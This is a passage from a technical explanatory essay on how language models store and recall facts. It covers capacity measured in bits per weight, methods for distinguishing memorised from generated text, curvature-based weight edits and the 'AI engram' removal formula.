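In Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer network, each subject is a single token with its own row in the embedding table. A language model usually splits "Angela Merkel" into several tokens, so she has no row of her own where training could store everything about her. Consistent with this, linear maps could read some information from the input embeddings of pretrained models, but they worked better on vectors from later layers, often between half and four fifths of the way through the model. The early layers must add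 much of the information to the vector, as the studies of lookup found, so their weights still have to supply the facts.

In another experiment, closer to ordinary language, they trained a small transformer on about 184,000 sentences about real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, with a separate token for each word. Linear maps read the right answer from the input embeddings 71% of the time. In a similar experiment that gave every name a single token, the figure was more than 97%. How a model splits names into tokens may therefore affect where it stores facts about them. For the pretrained models, they showed only that linear maps can read the answers, not that the models use the same selection mechanism.

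The evidence for geometric memory of links is further from ordinary factual recall, because Noroozizadeh and colleagues used artificial graphs and small to medium-sized networks trained from scratch. They also say that associative memory is enough to explain how transformers handle unconnected facts, and that the geometric view seems necessary only when facts depend on one another. The positions of stations on a railway line have many such connections, while a fact like Merkel's native language has few.

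### Read out or built?

Recall in the one-layer network passes all four tests of retrieval. Merkel's row persists between questions, and someone could replace it without changing any other subject's row. The attributes are random, so the network can answer correctly only if it has learned them, and the details of the answer come from the row. Recall still passes if the same numbers in the row encode several attributes, although removing just one attribute would then be harder.

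Linear decoding can also produce answers when there is nothing to retrieve, because a linear map turns any vector into some output. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) examined this with questions about invented people and things. Across 15 relations, the more linear a relation was, the more often models made up an answer instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84 in the four models tested. Linear decoding would explain how a model can name a plausible instrument for a musician who never existed, but these correlations don't prove that it causes the made-up answers.

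The two ends of an unseen path are a different case. Their closeness exists before anyone asks about it, so it passes the test of persistence. But it appeared in no training example, and removing it would mean moving at least one of the nodes, which would also change that node's scores with its neighbours. It resembles the mixture in the Hopfield network, which was stable although nobody had stored it. Unlike the mixture, it is correct, because it follows from links that the network did learn. The relation was largely constructed during training, so the network only has to read it out during recall.

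## How many bits of knowledge a weight can hold

Ravfogel and colleagues found that moving facts from a lookup matrix into the embeddings of their one-layer network did not save many weights. The number of weights therefore limits how much knowledge a network can store, wherever in the network it is stored. Researchers measure this limit in bits.

One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and choosing among *n* equally likely options takes log₂ *n* bits. If every month had 28 days, a 200-year period would contain 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 dates, so a birth date chosen at random from that period would contain about 16 bits.

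A model can also hold part of a fact. If it gives the right date a probability of *p*, then specifying the date with the model's help still takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, and the model supplies the rest:

$$\log_2 n - \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

A model that has stored the month and year of a date but not the day gives the right date a probability of 1/28. It has stored 11.2 of the date's 16 bits and lacks the other 4.8.

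A fact that is easy to guess takes fewer bits to store. If a model can use Angela Merkel's name alone to give "German" a probability of 0.9 as her mother tongue, raising that probability to 1 takes only 0.15 more bits.

### Switches and perceptrons

In *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, Willshaw (1971) looked for memories that use their storage almost as efficiently as information theory allows, even though one location can help store several messages. In one of his designs, the Associative Net, every weight is either 0 or 1 and starts at 0. To store a cue and its answer, the network sets every weight between an active input and an active output to 1. During recall, an output becomes active only if its weights from all the active inputs are 1.

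Suppose the network has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, with ten units active in each cue and each answer. After it stores about 6,900 random pairs, half of the million weights are on. An output that should stay off then has a 1 in 2¹⁰ chance of becoming active by mistake. With 990 such outputs, each answer contains about one wrong unit, and the number of errors rises quickly as more pairs are added. Choosing ten units out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, so the network stores at most 0.54 bits per weight.

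Palm (1980) calculated in *On associative memory* that a matrix of this size can store more than 688,000 bits if the patterns are more efficient than the ones in this example. For very large networks, the limit is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69 bits per weight, as Sacouto and Wichert (2023) explain in *Competitive learning to generate sparse representations for associative memory*. By comparison, the 1982 Hopfield network's limit of 0.138 patterns per unit comes to at most 0.28 bits for each distinct weight.

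As in the Hopfield network, the limit depends on how many errors one accepts. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014), in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, required a stored pattern to be recalled without errors, which gives a lower capacity than the usual calculation. They also studied a related network that is shown each pattern once, and found that at realistic sizes it reached only 20% to 40% of the capacity predicted for infinitely large networks.

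The other classical reference point is the perceptron, a single unit that adds up its weighted inputs and gives one of two answers, depending on whether the total is positive. Suppose it has to learn a random yes or no for each of *P* random input patterns. There are 2^P possible sets of answers, and Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a perceptron with *N* weights can learn this many of them:

$$2 \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \binom{P-1}{k}$$

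With two weights and four patterns, this comes to 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible sets, or half. The share is always half when there are twice as many patterns as weights. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) explains that in a large perceptron the share drops sharply from nearly all to nearly none around this point. Each answer is one bit, so the capacity is two bits per weight.

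*Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (2025) describes how Elizabeth Gardner reached the same figure in 1988 by a different method. She calculated what fraction of all possible weight settings gives the right answer to every pattern. Each new pattern rules out some settings, and the fraction falls to zero at two patterns per weight.

A perceptron's weights can have any precision, so someone reading them directly could in principle find far more than two bits in each. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* makes the same distinction for the brain. The number of states a connection can take limits how much information an ideal observer could read from it, but recalling a memory also requires retrieving that information through the network's own activity.

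### Invented biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured the capacity of transformers by training them on biographies of fictional people. A program chose each person's details at random, so the researchers knew exactly how much information the biographies contained.

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
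| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Subject studied | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| City of work | Fixed by the employer | 0 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The city of work adds no information because it is always the location of the employer's headquarters. A model that has learned where the 263 employers are headquartered can work out the city for any number of people. It has to learn the other details separately for each person.

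The researchers measured what a model had learned from its loss, which is the natural logarithm of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right text. They counted only the names and details, and ignored stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance". For *N* people and a model with *P* weights, the number of bits per parameter is

$$R = \frac{N \log_2 \dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N \log_2 \dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}$$

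Here $N_0$ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of details. The model's average losses are $p_1$ for names and $p_2$ for details. If the model predicts every detail perfectly, $p_2$ is zero and each person contributes the full 47.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, apart from small terms, the weights must hold at least as many bits as the numerator of this fraction. Their proof averages over random sets of biographies, because an engineer could build any one fixed set into a network's design without using any weights.

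Researchers trained models with between 1 million and 500 million weights on up to 10 million biographies. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in different wording, the best models stored at least 2 bits of knowledge per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. Models learned the facts almost perfectly if storing them all took no more than 1.8 bits per weight. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per weight.

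At 2 bits per parameter, a million weights hold 2 million bits, enough for the details of about 42,000 people without their names. The measurement also includes names. Storing which of the 160 million possible names are in the dataset takes about 12 bits per person, which reduces the number of people to about 33,000.

Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which they think is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They estimate that those sources contain about 20.5 billion words, so they are assuming, without having measured it, that a word contains less than 0.7 bits of knowledge on average.

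### Precision, architecture and junk

The models stored each weight as a 16-bit number during training. Rounding the weights to 8 bits afterwards, a form of quantisation, had almost no effect on the knowledge they stored. An 8-bit weight can hold at most 8 bits, so the models stored a quarter of the theoretical maximum. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, although training a model at that precision from the start might work better.

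The network's architecture mattered little when facts appeared 1,000 times in training. Models with Llama and Mistral architectures stored about 2 bits per weight, and so did models without MLPs. This adds to the evidence that attention layers can store facts, though it doesn't show how much they store in a model that also has MLPs. When facts appeared only 100 times, removing the MLPs reduced the capacity per weight by a factor of more than 1.5.

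Allen-Zhu and Li also tested mixture-of-experts models, which have many MLPs, called experts, in each layer and use only a few of them for each token. A model with 32 experts per layer used 8.8% of its weights at a time, but its capacity per weight was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model.

Other training data can have a much larger effect. In one experiment, seven eighths of the text described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. The facts in the remaining eighth still appeared 100 times each, but the model's capacity for them fell by a factor of 20. Capacity did not fall when the other text instead repeated facts about the same 1,000 people. Putting a special token before each biography in the useful eighth reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, apparently because the model learned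 which text was worth remembering. Good training can achieve 2 bits per weight, but a given model may hold much less.

### Random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) instead ask how much shorter a model makes the description of a particular text. Arithmetic coding can turn any model into a compression program that encodes a text in about log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the model gives that text.

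A short description is not enough to show that a model has memorised the text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a question asking for 2¹⁰⁰, which a model might answer because it can do arithmetic. They therefore compare the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the kind of text in question. They call what the model adds unintended memorisation:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{\max\big(p_{\text{model}}(x),\ p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)}$$

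Suppose a sentence about someone's birthday takes 30 bits to describe with the reference model and 14 with the trained model. The trained model has memorised 16 bits, about as many as a random birthday contains. If the sentence takes fewer bits with the reference model, the amount memorised is counted as zero.

To measure total capacity, the researchers used text without any general patterns. Each string had 64 tokens chosen at random from 2,048, so every token contained 11 bits and every string 704. They trained small GPT-style models on more and more strings. The number of memorised bits grew with the dataset up to a ceiling roughly proportional to the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights memorised about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings' worth.

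Across model sizes, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision raised it by only 9%. Morris and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, because training may not find the best possible weights.

They then trained models on ordinary web text. The models mostly memorised small datasets, but once the data exceeded a model's capacity, unintended memorisation fell and the model became better at predicting new text. One explanation is that a model without room for each passage has to use what passages have in common. The size of the fall also depends on the reference model used to measure memorisation. Here it was a larger model trained on all the data, and the small models could no longer match it on average.

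Large language models are far beyond this point. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model could hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about 0.002 bits per token. If the 3.6-bit figure also applies to models of this size, the weights can hold very little that is specific to an average passage.

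### Why 2 and 3.6 can both be right

Morris and colleagues describe their estimate as slightly larger than Allen-Zhu and Li's, but the two experiments measured different things.

| | Biographies | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| What the model learns | Facts in English sentences | Exact sequences of tokens |
| What counts | Names and personal details | Every token |
| Appearances of each item | 1,000 | About 57,000 for the model above, if the strings just fill it |
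| Bits per parameter | About 2 | About 3.6 |

A model trained on biographies also has to learn how the sentences work, which uses weights without adding to the bits counted. It has to produce a birth date after many different wordings, while a model trained on strings only has to continue each string the one way it has seen. The strings also appeared far more often, and the drop from 2 bits to 1 in the biography experiment shows how much repetition can matter. Nobody has measured how much each difference contributes.

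The match between the biography result and the perceptron's two bits per weight may well be a coincidence. The perceptron figure comes from a proof about a single unit that learns random yes-or-no answers, which doesn't predict how a transformer with many layers will store sentences.

### Estimating a model's size from obscure facts

If facts take up room, a model that knows more obscure facts should have more weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, April 2026) used this idea to estimate the sizes of models whose makers keep those sizes secret. Li put together 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty, such as when a little-known museum opened or what a particular computer scientist works on. Using models of known size, he fitted a line relating scores to the logarithm of model size, then used it to estimate the sizes of the others from their scores. His estimate for OpenAI's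 GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion weights.

Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan soon checked the work in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026). The scoring deducted points for wrong answers, but the code raised any negative score for a level to zero, contrary to the original paper's description. This raised the scores of small models, which guess more, so the line became flatter and the estimates for high-scoring models much larger. Sturgeon and Chan also found that 131 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They do not trust this number either, and take it as evidence that the estimates depend too much on the scoring.

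Li accepted the criticism and replied that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models" at present. His revised paper removes the penalty for wrong answers, drops 89 questions and fits the line to 93 models. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion weights, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The estimates also depend on how often a model refuses to answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is estimated at 892 billion weights and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, a difference Li attributes to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller model.

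The capacity argument alone gives a very weak lower bound on a model's size. Li estimates that a founding year contains about 9 bits. Even if all 1,400 answers contained that much, they would fit into 6,300 weights at 2 bits per weight. The questions are a small sample of what a model knows, so the size estimates come from the fitted line rather than from counting bits.

Another of Li's results is more robust. Among 100 models of known size released between 2023 and 2026, newer models did not score significantly better than older ones of the same size, although models improved greatly on reasoning tests in that period. Sturgeon and Chan confirmed this by reanalyzing the original data in several other ways. Better training methods have apparently not helped models store many more obscure facts in a given number of weights.

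### What capacity implies for reconstruction

Reconstruction cannot explain how a model recalls a birthday from the biographies, because nothing in an invented person's name or in general knowledge points to the date. A model that gives the right date with certainty must have got all 16 bits from training on her biography, so its recall passes the tests of causal dependence and origin. However, a model can reconstruct the city where she works from the name of her employer. For real facts, the share that general knowledge can supply lies between these two cases.

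Transformers with and without MLPs reached the same capacity of 2 bits per parameter, although they must process the facts differently. Knowing a model's capacity is therefore not enough to determine how it recalls facts.

It also doesn't show that facts are stored separately. In the perceptron, every answer restricts the possible values of all the weights together, so no weight belongs to a single answer. In the example of Willshaw's network, about half of the weights that store a pair also help store at least one other pair. Switching off all 100 weights for one pair would remove part of the answer for more than 60 other pairs. The network also doesn't record how many pairs use a weight, so the weights alone aren't enough to tell which ones are safe to switch off.

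Transformers may store facts in a similarly entangled way when they are nearly full. Allen-Zhu and Li found that removing the last layer from such models could destroy much more than that layer's proportional share of the knowledge. Their paper omits the details of this experiment, and the loss may also be because the last layer helps to read out facts that earlier layers store.

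## Telling memorised output from generated output

A model's capacity limits how much it can hold in total, but doesn't show whether it memorised a particular text. Exact reproduction doesn't show this either. For example, a model that continues "1, 2, 3" with "4, 5, 6" matches many training pages, but it would continue the sequence the same way if any one of those pages had been missing.

Researchers usually test for memorised text by completion, giving a model the opening of a training text and checking whether it produces the rest exactly. An exact match doesn't establish that the model meets any of the four tests of retrieval, because the model could produce the rest from a trace of that text, from general knowledge or from a pattern in the opening. Researchers use other methods to try to distinguish these sources, some based on the model's output and some on its weights.

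### Training with and without the text

The most direct method tests causal dependence. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, compared models trained with a text *x* and models trained without it:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big]$$

Here *S* is a random selection of training texts, *A*(*S*) is the model trained on it, and *M* is the share of tokens in *x* that this model predicts correctly. E is the average over many selections and training runs. If models trained with a news report correctly predict 80% of its tokens and models trained without it predict 50%, the report scores 0.3. The 50% is the share that a model can predict from training on other texts.

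Two training runs differ by chance, and retraining a model for every text would take far too much computation. So for each of three datasets, the researchers trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300, so the researchers could use the same 400 models to score every document. This is still impractical for large models, and researchers are still looking for substitutes that need less computation, as in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026).

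Some of the highest-scoring news articles were unusual texts, such as an announcement written entirely in capitals (0.65). A report about a suspended student in Texas scored 0.28. A formulaic notice about stock options scored only 0.04, because the models learned almost the same thing from near-copies about other companies. Among the roughly 38,000 documents with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to score lower (correlation −0.39).

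Zhang and colleagues wanted this result because they aimed to filter out common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is in France. But it means that a score can be low because the model doesn't need the text, learned it from another copy, or failed to learn it at all. In the second case, the document may still have helped to cause the recall, as the causal theory of memory allows.

### A prompt shorter than the text

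Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed a definition that needs only the finished model. If *y* is the text and *x*\* is the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly *y*, the compression ratio is the number of tokens in *y* divided by the number in *x*\*:

$$\mathrm{ACR}(y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

The text counts as memorised if the ratio is above a threshold, which they set at 1. To look for *x*\*, a program starts with five random tokens and adjusts them to try to make the model output the text. If this works, it tries again with one token fewer, and if not, with five more. The prompts it finds are often nonsense. Adding "Iron imper" to a request for a famous quote made a Llama 2 model reply with a line that begins "Imperfection is beauty".

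Few texts can be produced from a prompt shorter than themselves. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens there are $V^n$ texts of *n* tokens but fewer than $V^n/(V-1)$ shorter prompts, and each prompt leads to only one continuation if the model always picks the most likely token. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, at most about one random text in 50,000 can have a shorter prompt. The program found no shorter prompt for any of 100 random sequences, or for any of the sentences from news articles published after the models' training. Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion weights, had memorised almost half of a set of famous quotes. The program can miss the shortest prompt, so not finding one doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised a text.

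The compression ratio only partly tests where an output came from. When a short prompt produces a long text, the prompt cannot supply all the detail, so much of it must come from the weights. But the weights might supply a general rule that generates the text rather than a trace of the text itself.

### Counting, a poem and a serial number

The two definitions give different results for three simple cases:

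| Text | Trained with and without it | Shorter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers from 1 to 1,000 | Not memorised | Memorised |
| A famous poem | Memorised only if researchers remove every copy | Memorised |
| A random serial number that the model has learned | Memorised | Memorised, if a short enough prompt exists |

A model can learn to count without any particular page of numbers, so removing one from its training data changes nothing. Yet the short prompt "count from 1 to 1000" produces a very long output, so a test that compares their lengths would count the output as memorised. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge this problem and set such prompts aside because they are mainly interested in creative works. They also mention a possible remedy, setting the threshold by how well another language model that never trained on the text can compress it. That model would predict the numbers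 almost perfectly, so the threshold would be very high. Morris and colleagues use a reference model for the same purpose when they count memorised bits.

A model trained without one web page that quotes the poem can still learn it from hundreds of others, so removing that page shows only whether recall depends on that page. The question that matters for retrieval is whether recall depends on having learned the poem, and testing that requires removing every page that quotes it. The model could then produce only fragments.

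The serial number is the clearest case because nothing else predicts it. If each digit is one token, a model that has not trained on the number gets about one digit in ten right, and a model that has learned it gets them all right. The difference gives a score of 0.9. Compression is less suitable here. If the number has eight tokens and the natural question about it has twelve, the ratio of output length to prompt length is below 1, so the result depends on whether the search finds a shorter, stranger prompt.

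### Recited, reconstructed or recollected

These three texts also fit the three categories that Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, use for memorised text. They studied the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion weights and publicly available training data. A text counted as memorised if a model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They then sorted the texts by simple rules:

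- Recitation: the text has at least six duplicates in the training data, like the poem.
- Reconstruction: the text follows a template, either repeating the same tokens or increasing its numbers in regular steps, like the counting sequence.
- Recollection: the text is neither highly duplicated nor a template, like the serial number.

"Reconstruction" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of this account because it covers only two kinds of template. The rules sort texts by where the detail probably comes from, so they are relevant to the test of origin but don't measure origin. Prashanth and colleagues say that recitation and reconstruction might largely disappear under the definition that compares models trained with and without a text.

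Recitation made up most of the memorised text in every model. Recollection grew fastest with model size, from 4.5% of memorised texts in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest. Reconstruction hardly grew, apparently because small models had learned to continue simple templates almost as well as large ones.

To check whether the categories were useful, the researchers used features such as a text's predictability and number of duplicates to try to predict whether a model would memorise it. Three statistical models, one for each category, were more accurate overall than a single model for all texts. They also did better than three models based on a computer-chosen division, although the recollection model wrongly flagged many texts as memorised.

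The factors that affected memorisation differed between categories. Extra copies made memorisation more likely for texts with few duplicates but had little effect beyond five. Rare tokens made recollection less likely. An unusual opening made recitation and recollection more likely, but not reconstruction. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that an unusual opening leads to only one continuation and so acts as a unique index, whereas a common opening may begin a familiar template.

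### Guessed or recalled

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, asked whether these categories match differences in what the model does. For each 64-token text, they recorded the attention weights from each token to the earlier ones. The weights in each layer form a 64-by-64 grid, which they treated as an image. They trained small image classifiers to identify a text's category from these grids, then tried 54 ways of dividing the texts into categories.

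They judged each division by its worst category, using the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most members of a category and seldom includes others by mistake. The division into recitation, reconstruction, recollection and non-memorised text scored 64.7 out of 100. The best division had only three categories and scored 89.0:

- Guess: the text follows a template, or the opening determines roughly half or more of the continuation, as in repetitive computer code.
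- Recall: the model reproduces the text exactly, but the opening does not give it away to this extent.
- Non-memorised: the model does not reproduce the text.

Because three categories are easier to tell apart than four, the scores need adjusting for chance. After adjustment, the new division scored about 84 and the old one about 53. Most of the improvement came from merging recitation with recollection. A division that did this but kept the old definition of reconstruction scored 87.7, nearly as high as the top-scoring division.

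Dentan and colleagues conclude that recollection is not a separate mechanism, and that memorising a text after only a few exposures may be an illusion. They cite earlier work by Jing Huang, Diyi Yang and Christopher Potts, who found that most such texts have near-copies in the training data or follow templates that the rules missed. The attention grids alone cannot establish this, since they show where information moves but not what the MLPs contribute. Two texts could produce similar grids even if one left a much weaker trace in the weights.

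The grids also suggest where in the model the two kinds of output arise. For guessed texts, the most informative attention was in the lower layers and often linked a token to an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. For recalled texts, it was mostly in the last layers and linked each token to the few just before it. This agrees with another finding by Huang and her co-authors, that certain tokens in the opening trigger only some of the tokens that follow, and that the model fills in the rest with its general ability to predict language. So a model may partly reconstruct even a passage it recalls exactly, as people can when they recite verse.

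When the classifiers label a text as guessed, this suggests that much of its detail came from the cue, and the test of origin would not count that detail as retrieved. The classifiers don't test whether the model would have produced the same text without training on it. A text can count as guessed even if the opening determines only half of it, and the model may have memorised the other half.

### Removing the directions that few texts use

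Separating memorised output from generated output requires a change to the weights. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, looked for such a change using the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply a model's errors increase when its weights move in a given direction. The loss on a single memorised text is sharply curved, because small changes to the relevant weights can ruin its recall. But Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* explains that when the loss is averaged over many texts, memorisation is instead associated with low curvature.

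Suppose there are 100 texts and two directions in which the weights can move. The first affects only one memorised text, with a curvature of 50, so the average curvature across the 100 texts is 0.5. The second slightly affects every text, with a curvature of 2 for each, so the average is 2. Memorisation therefore tends to lie in directions that look flat on average, while abilities that many texts share tend to lie in more curved directions.

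Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, split weight matrices into components on this basis:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$$

Each component is an outer product, as in the matrix memories, but it represents a statistical pattern rather than one stored pair. The vectors $v_j$ are common patterns in a layer's input, and the $u_i$ are patterns in its output that affect the loss. A component's curvature is roughly the product of the strengths of its input and output patterns. The researchers kept the components with the highest curvature, which together accounted for 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this in the MLPs of three of the 32 layers in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with open training data.

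Before the edit, the model recited almost every text in two test sets. Afterwards it recited 3.4% of the passages from its training data and 16.1% of a set of historical quotes, although the researchers had not used the quotes to design the edit. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Accuracy kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
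| Answering factual questions from the weights | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised texts | 3–16% |

The difference between the two kinds of factual question suggests that the edit damaged knowledge in the weights more than the ability to understand a question. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on questions about who runs a company but barely changed on questions about a country's largest city.

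In one arithmetic problem, the edited model used exactly the same reasoning as before to count sheep in three cities, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The original model may have memorised some sums, or it may add numbers with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that deleting flat directions would harm either one. The same doubt applies to facts, so the edited model's worse recall of them does not prove that the original model stored them in the same way as memorised passages.

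An experiment with images shows more clearly that memorised items can mask a general ability. The researchers trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its pictures, so it could learn those labels only by memorising them. After the edit, the classifier gave the memorised label for 3.5% of these pictures, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%.

The edit shows that memorised texts as a group can be partly separated from reasoning, but it does not show that any one text can be separated from the others. It also may not erase the texts, since Merullo and colleagues expect that further training could bring some of them back. Curvature may also be a poor guide to individual items. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) examined a related measure in image generators, the curvature of the loss with respect to the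 input, and found that it did not reflect how often the model had copied a particular image.

### The search for AI engrams

In *AI Engram*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the part of a network's weights that belongs to one concept, using four criteria from neuroscience. The part should respond only to that concept (specificity) and reproduce the network's internal activity for it (reactivation). Adding the part to an untrained network should create the memory (sufficiency), and removing it should erase the memory (necessity). Specificity and necessity together closely match the test of separability.

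From these criteria they derived a formula for each weight matrix *W*:

$$W^+ = W\,\Sigma^+\,(\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-)^\dagger$$

Here $\Sigma^+$ is the sum, over examples of the target, of the outer product of the layer's input with itself, $\Sigma^-$ is the same sum over everything else, and † marks a generalised inverse. Roughly, the formula assigns the target a share of each input direction in proportion to how much the target uses that direction.

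The small matrix that stored German for Merkel and French for Deneuve shows what this does. With Merkel's cue as the target and Deneuve's as everything else, $W^+$ is exactly the outer product that storing Merkel's pair added. Subtracting it gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

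Merkel's cue now produces zeros, and Deneuve's still produces French. No one had to know Merkel's answer to remove it, only her cue.

The match depends on the cues being orthogonal. When they overlapped, Merkel's cue produced German plus half of French. The formula would still remove her cue's whole output without affecting Deneuve's, but that output includes the half of French that came from Deneuve's pair. The formula would also yield an "engram" for the cue (1, 0, 0, 0), which the matrix never learned, because that cue also produces an output. The formula thus identifies what the weights do with an input, which may not be a trace of having learned it, so it does not test causal dependence.

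Removing one of ten classes from an image classifier left its accuracy on the other nine largely intact. In a classifier with 100 classes, removing one lowered accuracy on closely related classes, such as other trees when maple was removed, by an average of 0.8 percentage points and had almost no effect on the rest.

Kwon and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about invented authors, then removed a tenth of this material from the model. Exact recall of the removed material fell to 0.03, on a scale where 1 is the level before removal and 0 is the level of a model that never learned it. The best of the slower methods they compared reached 0.09. But on a measure of how well removal concealed the earlier training on the erased answers, where 1 is perfect, their model scored only 0.65, while the best method scored 0.95. That training therefore still had some influence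 on the model after exact recall was almost gone.

Most of the removable part was in the query and key matrices and in the MLP's gate, which controls how strongly its hidden units respond. Editing only these worked as well overall as editing every matrix. Since they largely determine what a layer responds to, the edit may have stopped the model from recognising the questions without erasing all the information needed to answer them.

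### From texts to facts

Most of these methods were designed for exact text, but a fact such as Merkel's mother tongue can be stated in many ways. The compression definition is the hardest to apply to facts. If the answer is the single token "German", no prompt can be shorter, so the ratio cannot exceed 1. A whole sentence containing the fact can have a higher ratio, but that ratio measures memorisation of the sentence's wording rather than of the fact.

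A model may also lose one wording of a fact but keep the fact. Researchers at Microsoft trained a Llama 2 model to forget Harry Potter, and it seemed to have forgotten when asked in English. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that it could still answer the same questions correctly in Russian.

Comparing models trained with and without a document works for facts in principle, because one can measure accuracy on text that words the same facts differently. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison using pairs of news articles. A report on a hockey game had a memorisation score of 0.14, and training on it raised accuracy on a lightly reworded version by 0.07. An article about a turkey recall scored 0.21 but raised accuracy on a much less similar article about the same recall by only 0.04. These are single examples from small models, and accuracy over all the tokens of an article mostly reflects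 its wording. The researchers expected more capable models to carry more information between texts that share a meaning but few words.

In the curvature results, the edit that removed nearly all recitation preserved at least 74% of the original accuracy on factual questions, so most of this knowledge does not depend on the deleted components the way exact text does. Well-known facts may survive because the model learned them in many wordings and can retrieve them by several paths, or because they are easier to guess. Rare facts, which appear in fewer wordings in the training data, behaved more like memorised passages.

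To test a real fact properly, researchers would have to remove every statement of it from the training data, in every wording and language, along with anything a model could infer it from. This is rarely feasible for a fact as widely published as Merkel's mother tongue. It is easy with invented people, because their details appear only in texts the researchers control.

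## Facts that are encoded but not recalled

A model that answers a question wrongly may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned the fact but failed to recall it for that question. Psychologists faced the same uncertainty with people who fail to recall a word. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, called a memory available if it is still stored, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test.

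In one experiment, 929 high-school students heard lists of up to 48 words, with a category name before each word or small group of words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". Half then wrote down the words they remembered on a blank sheet, while the other half did so on a sheet listing the category names. The names helped most when each of 48 words had its own category. In that case, students recalled about 35 words with the names and about 16 without. Both groups had learned the list in the same way, so the difference must have arisen during recall.

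Tulving and Pearlstone also checked for guessing. For one list of 24 words, students given the category names wrote down 3.1 more words than students without them, and got 1.7 more right. Lucky guesses would account for about 0.16 correct words, judging by how often people name these words as examples of the categories. This rules out guessing by someone with no memory of the list, but a student could still have remembered only that one word meant something explosive, and needed the cue "weapons" to turn that into "bomb".

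### Ten questions about each fact

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Nitay Calderon and colleagues made a similar distinction for language models. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Each fact has ten questions:

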